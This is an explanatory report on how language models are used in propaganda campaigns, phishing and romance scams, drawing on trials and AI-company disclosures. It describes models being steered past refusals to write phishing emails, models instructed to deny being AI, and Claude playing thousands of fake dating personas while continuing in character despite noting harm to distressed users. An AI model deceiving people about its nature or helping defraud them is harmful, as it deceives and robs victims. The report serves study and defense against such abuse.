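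The articles also contained about a third as much quotation as those in the ordinary French press. Nearly 10% of them shared more than half their sentences with another article on the sites, compared with 2.5% of the ordinary articles. So using a language model to write articles does not always hide that they were mass-produced. Icard and colleagues did not measure how many people read the articles.

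### Where the audiences came from

One episode in the Rybar case resembles an experiment on reach. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI later found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827. The model's skill cannot explain a gap that large, because it wrote all the tweets in response to the same prompt. Six tweets are a small sample, and some may have had more interesting subjects than others, but the result fits the argument that distribution limits reach.

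The Chinese operators had many accounts but few real followers. According to one of their own reports, a unit made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. Their campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, did even worse. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and the operators apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help. None of the campaign's videos OpenAI found had more than four views.

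Anthropic likewise found that most of the content drew little or no response from real people, and that it reached the most people when state media distributed it over FM, shortwave and satellite radio or global television. These outlets already had audiences before they used Claude. The model may have helped them produce more or employ fewer people, but Anthropic offers no evidence that more people tuned in as a result. Even on established channels, an individual item could reach few people. One Telegram post that Anthropic traced to Claude had about 2,000 views.

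An operation without its own broadcaster can still reach an audience through other outlets. The pro-Russian operation in Africa got its articles into established newspapers under the name of Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no record of him there, and his photograph matched an old profile of a law student in St Petersburg. His name appeared on 53 articles, while most of the operation's Facebook pages that OpenAI could check had almost no followers. A fluent writer could have invented Godsin without AI, but a Russian office with a language model can produce such columns even if it has no fluent writer.

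Storm-1516 reaches larger audiences by planting its stories with influencers. The Clemson study *State-sponsored agenda setting* found that its stories about Zelenskyy's luxuries made up about 8% of the discussion of him on X in their first week but only 1% in the second. While a story was spreading, posts linking him with corruption in general rose from about 10% of the discussion to 17%. US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of the network's stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). That would put the story in Category Five by Nimmo's definitions, above any operation that Anthropic and OpenAI rated.

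Covert operations like this one may also be taking over work from official state media. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, keeps a database of more than 400 false Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) reports that covert operations became the largest source of these claims in 2025, with Storm-1516 the most prominent. However, the database counts every claim equally, whether nobody read it or a vice president repeated it.

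Storm-1516 is the best example of a propaganda campaign that used language models and succeeded in changing what people talked about. But the influencers who spread its stories can account for most of its reach, and nobody has tested whether the stories would have spread less without the machine-written news around them.

Some operators may care less about reaching the public than about impressing their clients, whom they may deceive more successfully than anyone else. The Turkish company active in Malaysia sold a system of about a thousand fake X accounts that let users choose how many artificial views to give each target. One user requested a million views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. In Argentina, much of the activity consisted of fake accounts commenting on articles that the same operation had written, and OpenAI concluded that the aim was to make the articles appear to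 attract engagement. A language model helps with that by making the commenters sound different from one another.

### Elections

People most expected AI propaganda to do damage in elections. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts warned that the 2024 US presidential race would be the "first AI election", with voters unable to escape faked images and fabricated evidence of fraud.

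Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content had made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use that the magazine *Wired* had collected from elections around the world. In half of them, nobody had meant to deceive anyone. Some politicians, for instance, had used AI to translate their speeches. For the other half, they judged that people could have made similar material cheaply without AI.

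Those reviews are better evidence about fake pictures, voices and videos than about language models. Image and video generators are a different technology, though companies often sell them together with language models in one product. A fact-checker can examine and label a fake video of a candidate, but a machine-written comment looks like any other comment, and if it expresses an opinion there may be no false statement to check. The reviews could therefore have missed much machine-written text.

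How hard campaign material is to make without AI also depends on the medium. In the 2026 midterm campaign, one AI-generated advertisement showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Someone skilled with editing software could have made such a picture without AI, though a convincing video would have taken far more work. A campaign staff member can write the text of an attack advertisement in half an hour.

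AI images and video were more common in 2026. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project thinks this is an underestimate. But the advertisements it tracks are ordinary political campaigning, and many may have misled nobody. The increase is evidence that campaigns have adopted the technology, not that covert operations have grown or that the advertisements changed votes.

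According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the fake video about James Talarico was probably AI-generated and appeared on October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, so the operators had help spreading them from language models that weren't their own.

There is little public evidence that covert operators used language models effectively in the midterms. OpenAI reported two Chinese campaigns in June, one blaming data centres for rising electricity bills and the other attacking US tariffs. Both got little or no response, and OpenAI found no sign that they had shifted opinion. In October, US officials feared that foreign governments would use chatbots to plan campaigns against the midterms, but Drozdiak reported that it was not clear that any were doing so.

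It is too early to draw a firm conclusion from this. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, wrote two weeks after the vote that fundamental questions remained about how reliable and effective the technology was. Fewer people may also have been looking for influence campaigns, since sources cited by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, said that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies had weakened before the election.

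One of the Russian state-media accounts using Claude belonged to someone who spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Anthropic did not measure whether these claims affected anyone's vote, and isolating their effect would be very hard because they were part of a broader Russian media campaign.

### Two explanations for the small audiences

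Low reach could mean that models do little for propagandists, or that investigators mostly find the campaigns that fail. The first explanation fits the six tweets, the many fake accounts that interacted mainly with one another, and the study of DC Weekly, in which the model increased output without making articles more persuasive.

The second explanation has some support, because Anthropic closed several operations before they could build an audience. A more careful operator might also avoid hosted models. According to OpenAI, the Chinese police appear to have relied mainly on models they could run themselves. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) describes the reports from technology companies and independent monitors as only a glimpse of what foreign adversaries are doing.

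People outside AI companies also search for these campaigns. Journalists, French officials and university researchers investigated Storm-1516's websites without access to its operators' prompts. A campaign with millions of readers would leave stories, links and accounts for such investigators to follow, though they might never learn that a model had written the text. They could have missed some successful campaigns, but it would be surprising if many large AI-driven campaigns had reached real public audiences and nobody had noticed any of them.

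For campaigns that publish to the public, the first explanation is better. Models have made these campaigns cheaper and more flexible but have had little visible effect on how many people they reach. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told reporters in 2025 that propagandists could now both develop and deliver material with unprecedented efficiency, speed and scale, according to Axios. The evidence since then supports his claim about developing material much more than his claim about delivering it. In October 2026, DiResta took the similar position that generative AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, even though their effect on opinion remains an open question.

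Small audiences are much less reassuring when an operation targets particular people, because it succeeds if one of them stops speaking, and hardly anyone else needs to see the posts. The Chinese police unit claimed to have posted abuse at dissidents, provoked them into replying and then reported the replies to X in the hope of getting the dissidents' accounts restricted. OpenAI could not confirm that this happened, but X had restricted the account of one of the people named.

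Private conversation is also where the laboratory evidence on persuasion is most worrying. The network linked to the Iranian opposition had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. It also analysed nearly 52,000 messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Anthropic could see these conversations because the network used Claude. If the network had run an open-weight model on its own computers, only the contacts would have seen them.

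## Do language models deceive victims better than human scammers?

Nobody has yet shown that language models deceive victims better than human scammers. In trials with single emails, the models have roughly matched professional writers, but a specialist who researched each target did far better. In a week of friendly texting, a model won more trust than people with six hours of training did, though only 22 volunteers finished that experiment. The models' clearest advantage is their low price, which can matter more than the quality of any one message.

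### Emails that nobody received

*Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) showed early on how cheap personalised fraud could become. Hazell had GPT-4 write a short program that collected the Wikipedia page of every British MP elected in 2019. GPT-3.5 turned the pages into biographies, which OpenAI's models used to write a different email to each of more than 600 MPs. In one of GPT-4's samples, a supposed constituent praised the MP's language skills and trade-union family and attached a report on inequality. GPT-4's training made it refuse direct requests for phishing emails, so Hazell asked it what makes such emails effective and put the answers into his instructions.

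Each email cost a fraction of a cent. Hazell argued that this would make it worthwhile to tailor messages to ordinary people, not just to the rich or powerful.

Hazell never sent the emails, so his study could not show how many MPs would have opened the attachment. He compared OpenAI's newer models with an older one but not with a human writer. Kapoor and colleagues therefore counted his study among those that offer no evidence of marginal risk. In Goldstein and Sastry's terms, the study showed that the attack was plausible and cheap, but not how well it would perform.

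### Trials in real inboxes

In early tests on recipients, phishing emails written by people worked better than those written by language models. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30% to 44% of recipients clicked the link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a phishing email credible and relevant.

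A year later the gap seemed to have closed. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities with the offer of a $5 gift card. They told the volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly divided them into four groups. In the first group, which received an ordinary spam message lightly edited to get past email filters, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for both an expert's email and fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person could correct before sending.

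For the automated emails, a program searched the web for each volunteer, compiled a profile and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a message based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. The volunteers had given their university and field of work when they signed up, which made the profiling easier. In the group with human help, the researchers changed the text of about half the emails, usually by only a word or two.

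The matching click rates don't establish that the expert and the model are equally effective. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points in either direction. The expert also wrote one email for the whole group, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, while the model tailored every message, so the trial doesn't show how well the expert could have done by studying each person. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates from the same 101 people.

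*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) had a far larger sample, the roughly 9,000 employees of a public university. Lateral phishing comes from inside an organisation, typically from a colleague's account that an attacker has taken over. The study compared emails written by a language model with emails written by communications professionals, none of them tailored to individuals. The model's emails got slightly more clicks (12.7% against 10.1%) and led slightly more people to enter data on the fake page (5.1% against 3.6%). The model did best with messages tied to current events, and about as well as the professionals when the email seemed to come from the recipient's supervisor.

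*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with individually researched emails. It tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's regular security training, so they knew that fake phishing emails might arrive. The researchers gave their program only each employee's email address, and it read the first five search results for that address. Small open-weight models then wrote a profile of the employee, chose a plausible sender from a prepared list and composed the email.

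A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote to another 100 people by hand, with five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write each email. Of the people who received these emails, 24.2% clicked, compared with 10.4% of those who received the models' emails. (Czybik and colleagues report 10.0% for the models, but that is a share of emails sent, while their other figures are shares of emails delivered.) The difference is too large to be explained by chance, even with only 100 people in the expert's group.

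| Trial | People | How the human emails were made | Clicks on human emails | Clicks on model emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | With expert rules | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | One expert email for the whole group | 54% | 54% |
| Bethany and colleagues | About 9,000 | Shared messages by communications professionals | 10.1% | 12.7% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | Seven minutes of expert work per person | 24.2% | 10.4% |

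Figures can be compared only within a row, because Heiding's volunteers expected messages from strangers and Czybik's had just received a warning about phishing. None of the trials used a model released in 2026. Czybik and colleagues chose small models that a criminal could run privately on a single graphics card, and in a side test ChatGPT produced better profiles than these did. A current hosted model might well close much of the gap with the expert, but nobody has published a trial that shows this.

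Czybik and colleagues' main claim is that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, from about 4% for generic emails. Much of that difference comes from comparing different people. The tailored emails went only to staff with some information about them online, while most of the generic emails went to staff with none. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 staff with information online, and 5% to 7% of them clicked. By this comparison, tailoring made staff about one and a half to two times as likely to click.

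Tailoring also worked worst on the people with the most information online. Only 6.3% of them clicked on tailored emails, barely more than clicked on generic ones, and emails written by the human worked better on this group. Given a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase it and leave out the specific details that make an email convincing. Prominent staff may also be more careful.

Some newer studies ask people to judge emails instead of tricking them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had volunteers rate how suspicious they found machine-written and real phishing emails, because testing the emails on their actual targets would have raised serious ethical problems. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) examined which workplace details make machine-written phishing believable, using participants who knew the messages were simulated. Such studies can help explain why an email works, but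 people looking for signs of fraud behave differently from people going through their inbox.

### A worse email at a much lower price

The models in Czybik and colleagues' trial wrote less convincing emails than the expert, but many criminals would still be better off using them because each click would cost less. Each tailored email cost about 3 cents, so if one recipient in ten clicks, a click costs about 30 cents. The expert spent seven minutes on each email and about one recipient in four clicked, so each click took almost half an hour of skilled work. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, that is about $14 a click.

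An attacker could send everyone the same template for almost nothing, so the extra clicks from tailoring are the fairer measure of what the model adds. Among staff with information online, about 5% clicked on a generic email written by a person and about 10% on a tailored one. Switching to tailored emails would cost an attacker roughly 55 cents per additional click. Using a model to write the generic email brought no clear benefit.

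Heiding and colleagues found an even larger difference in cost. Doing their program's work by hand for four targets took an average of 34 minutes per target, mostly for research. The program did the same work for about 4 cents per target. If one tailored email in 200 led to a theft (an invented figure), the manual attack, at $30 an hour, would break even only if the average theft brought in $3,400. The automated attack would break even at $8. Automation therefore makes it profitable to target many people who have too little money to justify a manual attack.

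Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large campaigns, provided the attackers recover the cost of building the tool. They calculated this from attackers' incentives and did not observe criminals' earnings. Attackers still have to pay for web addresses, for fake login pages, and for turning stolen passwords into money. As these costs make up more of the total, cheaper emails matter less.

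Saving time and money also matters little to an attacker who wants one particular person. If the target is the finance director who can approve a large payment, a better email is worth half an hour's work, or even a week's. But an intruder who only needs a way into an organisation can use anyone's account. In Czybik and colleagues' trial, the models' emails drew 330 clicks from one university for about $100.

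### A week of friendly texting

A phishing email has to deceive someone for a few seconds, while romance-baiting takes weeks. Gressel and colleagues divide it into three stages. In the "hook", workers send out messages, such as a text that appears to be meant for someone else, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. In the "line", they build the relationship. In the "sinker", a senior scammer takes over and pitches the fake investment.

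From their interviews with 145 insiders, Gressel and colleagues conclude that 87% of scam labour consists of systematic conversation that a model could readily take over. The figure comes from one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, where 87% worked on the hook and the line, and the other 13% handled the sinker, the final stage, along with management, money laundering and technology. Other insiders described a similar division of labour, and 127 of the 145 mentioned a systematic handover between stages, but the exact share may not hold elsewhere. The figure also counts staff rather than skill or profit. Scam bosses keep the final stage for their best people because one mistake there can waste weeks of work.

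To test whether a model could do the line stage, the researchers recruited volunteers for what they called a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was a program built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the researchers did not reveal this until the end. Both partners used invented life stories and followed a daily agenda based on real scam playbooks, though the researchers kept the conversations platonic.

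The program needed many extra features to pass as human. It split long replies into several short texts, added typos, waited before answering and went offline overnight. It also kept summaries of earlier days, and started a new conversation if the volunteer had been silent for a while and seemed open to talking.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform. Gressel and colleagues report that 46% did so when the model asked and 18% when the human asked. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that volunteers gave the model an average of 3.78 on a trust scale from 1 to 5, and the human 3.31. The model scored significantly higher for emotional trust and for the sense of connection. It also scored higher for reliability, meaning whether volunteers thought their partner would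 keep a promise, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The percentages mean that about ten of the 22 volunteers installed the model's app and about four installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no test result. Because the same people answered both requests, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level in an exact test only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's. The evidence on trust is stronger because it uses everyone's scores rather than a few yes-or-no decisions.

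The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the model asked volunteers to try a productivity app that, according to Greenberg, it said it had written. The researchers used different apps so that nobody would notice two partners asking for the same thing. But trying a friend's own app is a personal favour, and people might agree to that more readily than to downloading a game, whether a human or a model asked. The researchers could have controlled for this by having half of the human partners recommend the productivity app and half of the models recommend the game.

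The human partners were university staff who took part as one of their regular duties, after six hours of training over two days. Greenberg's article describes the human as an expert in romance scams, which seems inconsistent with that background. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their partners lacked a real scammer's months of experience and desperation, and that real scammers would probably do better. The experiment shows that a model can beat beginners, but it didn't test workers who chat with the help of ChatGPT, as some already do in scam compounds. A syndicate deciding whether to replace its workers would want to know how a model alone compares with a worker who uses one.

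Some of the model's advantage probably came from its attentiveness. Volunteers sent most of their messages to it, and one called it "a very good listener". A program can reply warmly at any hour without getting bored, while a scam worker has to manage dozens of other conversations. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank as people caught it arguing for wrong answers. A friendly chat about work and food offers far fewer chances to catch a lie, which may be why trust lasted for a week.

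Only one volunteer worked out unaided that a partner was a machine, according to Greenberg. Others had doubts, but the model reassured them. When it forgot a name or introduced itself twice, it apologised for being forgetful. Yet when the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, as scam victims also tend to see the warning signs afterwards. But guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the volunteers must have noticed real differences. Warning them at the start would have ruined the experiment, but it might have helped them use what they noticed.

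### Harmless messages

Claude and GPT-4o had safeguards meant to stop them from posing as people, but a single instruction not to reveal that they were AI overrode those safeguards. In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues gave the same persona to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then asked in five ways whether they were AI. The models never admitted it in 300 attempts.

The researchers repeated this test on newer models in 2026, and Greenberg reports mixed results. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted to being AI when the other person said that the deception was unethical and demanded an admission. When the other person only asked whether they were bots, ChatGPT admitted it less than half the time and Claude never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted it in either case.

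Gressel and colleagues then tested three filters that developers can use to screen messages. They could not ethically send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues covering the first two stages. Three specialists in these scams checked 40% of the dialogues for realism. The researchers also created other kinds of scam conversations and ordinary chats for comparison. They counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

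| Conversations (250 of each kind) | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective API (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% flagged | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

When the researchers checked the messages that had triggered the filters in the romance-baiting dialogues, every one was a false alarm, so the 18.8% includes no recognised scams. OpenAI's tool, for example, had classified an affectionate joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

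This was a hard test for OpenAI's and Google's tools, which mainly look for abusive or harmful language and missed every tax scam too. Llama Guard's results are more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams, in which the scammer makes threats and urgently demands money. It could not detect romance-baiting because no single message contained anything wrong. A reminder to eat lunch reads the same from a scammer as from a friend, so a filter strict enough to block it would also block many messages between real friends.

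The evidence of fraud is in how the conversation develops and in its context. Gressel and colleagues suggest looking for patterns over many days, such as intimacy that grows unusually fast and then turns to investments. The model's host may also be able to see that one customer is using the same invented life story in forty chats, with an instruction to deny being an AI. The filters in the test did not look for these patterns. But if a human takes over for the sinker, when the victim is asked for money, the host may never see that request, which is the most incriminating part.

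Anthropic told Greenberg that the study did not reflect its current safeguards. The company now tests each new model on simulated romance scams before launch, and Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of them. The researchers replied that the test probably includes the appeal for money, which makes the scam much easier to recognise. Both could be right, since a model that refuses to pitch a fake investment may still spend a month befriending the victim.

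Phishing emails are also hard to block, because a well-written one can differ from a genuine invitation only in the sender's intentions. A ban on such text would stop honest people from writing invitations. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but would write the same text if the request just said "email". The models never refused to research a target.

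The recipient's side has more evidence to work with, because a phishing email has to include a link or some other way to act. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious various emails were, and it identified 97.25% of 363 phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten, which most offices would find unusable, would still have about a 15% chance of blocking none of the 18. The commercial filter at Czybik and colleagues' university flagged just one of their 3,949 emails, so ordinary filters may be much weaker than a model asked to judge how suspicious an email is.

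### From an app to a bank transfer

None of these experiments shows how many people would have lost money. Most of the email trials recorded only clicks. A click may do no harm if the recipient then becomes suspicious or if a stolen password is useless without a second login step. Bethany and colleagues went furthest by recording who entered data, and only about 40% of those who clicked on the model's emails did so.

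The gap is wider for romance-baiting. Installing a free app takes a minute and can be undone, while victims of the real scam often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Someone who would try a friend's app might refuse to send that friend $500. The volunteers also knew they were in a university study, so they had some reason to assume their partners were safe. Researchers can't ethically take people's savings, but they could offer volunteers a bonus and have the partner ask for it, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with charity donations. The sums would still be small.

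The experiment also skipped the first contact, when scammers lose most of their targets. The volunteers had agreed to text for 15 minutes a day, whereas a stranger who gets a wrong-number text can ignore it. Even so, 10 of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the experiment. The experiment also lasted only a week, while a real scam lasts weeks or months, which would give a model more opportunities to contradict itself.

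Other differences could make real victims easier to deceive. The volunteers came from a university and its networks and probably knew more about technology than most people scammers target. Scammers also look for lonely, trusting people and drop anyone who keeps asking doubtful questions, while the researchers had to work with whoever signed up.

A syndicate could measure all this directly by giving half of its new targets to a model and half to its workers, passing both groups to the same senior scammers and counting the money. The model would not need to be good at asking for money, because a person would still handle the final stage. It would only have to deliver victims who were as ready to pay as the workers' victims, for less than it costs to keep the workers.

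## How much has fraud changed in practice?

Some scam networks now use language models in almost every part of their business, and one used a model to send more than two million messages in two weeks. Reported fraud losses have also risen, but they grew faster before ChatGPT came out, and no official figures measure how much of the rise is due to models.

### Why a scammer might prefer to sound absurd

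Many people have had an email from a supposed Nigerian official who needs help moving a fortune out of the country. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. The scammers are lying anyway, so they could claim to be in a country that arouses less suspicion, such as Portugal. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, suggested that they benefit from the suspicion.

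Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes a lot of work. If someone corresponds for a week and then backs out, the scammer has done that work for no money. An absurd story puts such people off at the start, so a larger share of those who reply will eventually pay.

In Herley's model, talking to everyone who replies is profitable only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

where *d* is the share of people who would pay, *C* is the cost of a conversation and *G* is the profit from someone who pays. If 1% would pay, each success has to earn more than 99 times the cost of a conversation.

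Suppose each victim pays $2,000 and each conversation costs $50 in labour, so *G* is $1,950. The scammer then makes money only if more than 2.5% of the people who reply pay. The table compares two emails, using invented numbers.

| | Far-fetched email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 100 | 1,000 |
| People who pay $2,000 | 8 | 20 |
| Result if a conversation costs $50 | $11,000 profit | $10,000 loss |
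| Result if a conversation costs $1 | $15,900 profit | $39,000 profit |

The plausible email yields 12 more victims, but the scammer has to hold 900 more conversations to find them. That is worthwhile if each conversation costs less than about $27. Handing only half the work to a model would bring the cost low enough.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on how much either kind of email earns. Perhaps newcomers copy an old format because it takes little effort. But the economic argument doesn't depend on the Nigerian emails, and scam compounds also screen out unpromising targets.

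Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied Herley's argument to language models. They thought that experiments on phishing emails missed the main risk, because scams were limited by the work of persuading people who had already replied. A model can keep talking to hostile or bemused targets, so a scammer can use a subtler story even if it attracts more of them. Models' tendency to make things up confidently, a defect in most jobs, would also help a scammer. They expected that one person with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of scams at once.

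A scammer who would otherwise hire staff at normal wages saves a lot by using a language model. The saving is much smaller, or even negative, for scam compounds, where insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than a model.

Cheap conversation also weakens a defence that Herley proposed, which was to waste scammers' time with plausible targets who would never pay, as hobbyists called scam-baiters already did. In one of his examples, making real victims ten times rarer cut the number a scammer could profitably find about a thousandfold. A decoy does far less damage if it wastes only a few cents' worth of a model's output, though it could still tie up the person who handles the final request for money.

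### A dating service staffed mostly by a model

The largest documented case of a model talking to victims involves a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. The studio targeted people in the United States and advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 fake personas on the apps, all played by Claude, talking with at least 25,000 users.

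Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in that time, or up to 94 per user. Sending as many by hand would have taken about 280 workers, each sending a message every minute for ten hours a day without a day off. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps.

The studio instructed Claude never to admit it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software faked likes and profile visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, its written reasoning mentioned the harm, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress, but it still replied in character. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in any single conversation revealed how the studio made its money.

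Users paid for the conversation itself, buying coins in the app to refill an allowance that matching and messaging used up. A long conversation takes effort from Herley's scammer, but here it also brought in revenue, so the studio had little reason to drop sceptical users as long as they kept writing. It also didn't need anyone skilled at persuading users to make a bank transfer. This may be why it could hand so much of the work to a model.

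About a quarter of the profiles still belonged to real people, gig workers whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. The studio used them mainly to appear live on camera and follow users back from a real account, which Claude could not do. A user who has had a video call with one match has good reason to believe that the others are real too, so a few workers could make thousands of fake profiles more credible. Even these workers wrote little, because a smaller model suggested three replies and they tapped one.

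The case shows that a model can take over conversation on a large scale. How much more money the studio made as a result is unknown, because Anthropic gives no figure for what users spent and nobody has compared the network with a similar one staffed only by people.

### Romance agents and fake lawyers

In the scams that OpenAI described in February 2026, people did more of the work. In one, probably run from Cambodia, scammers posed as an exclusive dating agency for Indonesian men. They used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements, which they aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship the man wanted, and sent him to the messaging app Telegram.

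A mixture of automated replies and workers using ChatGPT took over there. Once a target trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" pressed him to complete a series of "missions", each requiring a larger payment than the last. The scammers called the final and largest payment the "kill". Their daily reports, written with ChatGPT, listed how much they hoped to get from each man. In one letter they demanded 20.5 million rupiah. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it would be closer to $1,200.

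This arrangement fits Herley's model quite well. The chatbot did the low-effort early work with anyone who clicked, and people spent their time on the men who got further. The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

The second scam, also probably from Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators invented at least six law firms and impersonated real lawyers and the FBI, offering to recover the victims' losses for a fee. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. They also used it to make fake bar association cards and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from asking others for advice.

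Herley had mentioned recovery scams, in which earlier victims may be unusually promising targets. A scammer with a list of such people has less need to filter targets, so here a model probably helped mainly by making foreign workers sound like American lawyers. According to ASIS International, the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion.

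Three years after Schneier and Raghavan suggested that organised crime might stop needing the people it kidnapped or indentured to run scams, there was little sign that it had. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network around Poipet in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate the police. Its members also used ChatGPT to create advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and work permits, which suggests that the network still needed people to chat with victims. Other members kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to escape attempts.

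OpenAI (2025) had already observed that the groups it banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. The dating apps are an exception and may be an early example of what others will do as models get cheaper.

### Losses before and after ChatGPT

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints from the American public to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion.

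| Year | Reported losses | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so models can explain almost none of the increase up to then. Losses grew by an average of 57% a year in the two years before its release and 27% a year in the three years after. The yearly increase in dollars was slightly larger after the release, at about $3.5 billion compared with $3.1 billion before. Losses might have levelled off without models, but these totals can't show whether they would have.

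Several other things were changing too. Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the 2025 losses, more than half the total, and accounted for about half of the increase since 2024. Victims can use it to send large sums abroad, and the payments are very hard to reverse. Fake cryptocurrency investments alone cost victims $7.2 billion, and the FBI attributes these scams largely to forced-labour operations in Southeast Asia. If those operations expand, losses will rise even if their workers don't use language models.

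Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025. The eightfold jump in 2024 is probably due in good part to changes in how people filed complaints or how the FBI sorted them, so it is weak evidence of an effect of AI.

### Counting AI scams

For 2025, the FBI also counted complaints related to AI for the first time. It received 22,364, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of total losses.

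| Type of crime | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support scams | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance scams | $19 million | 2.0% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money.

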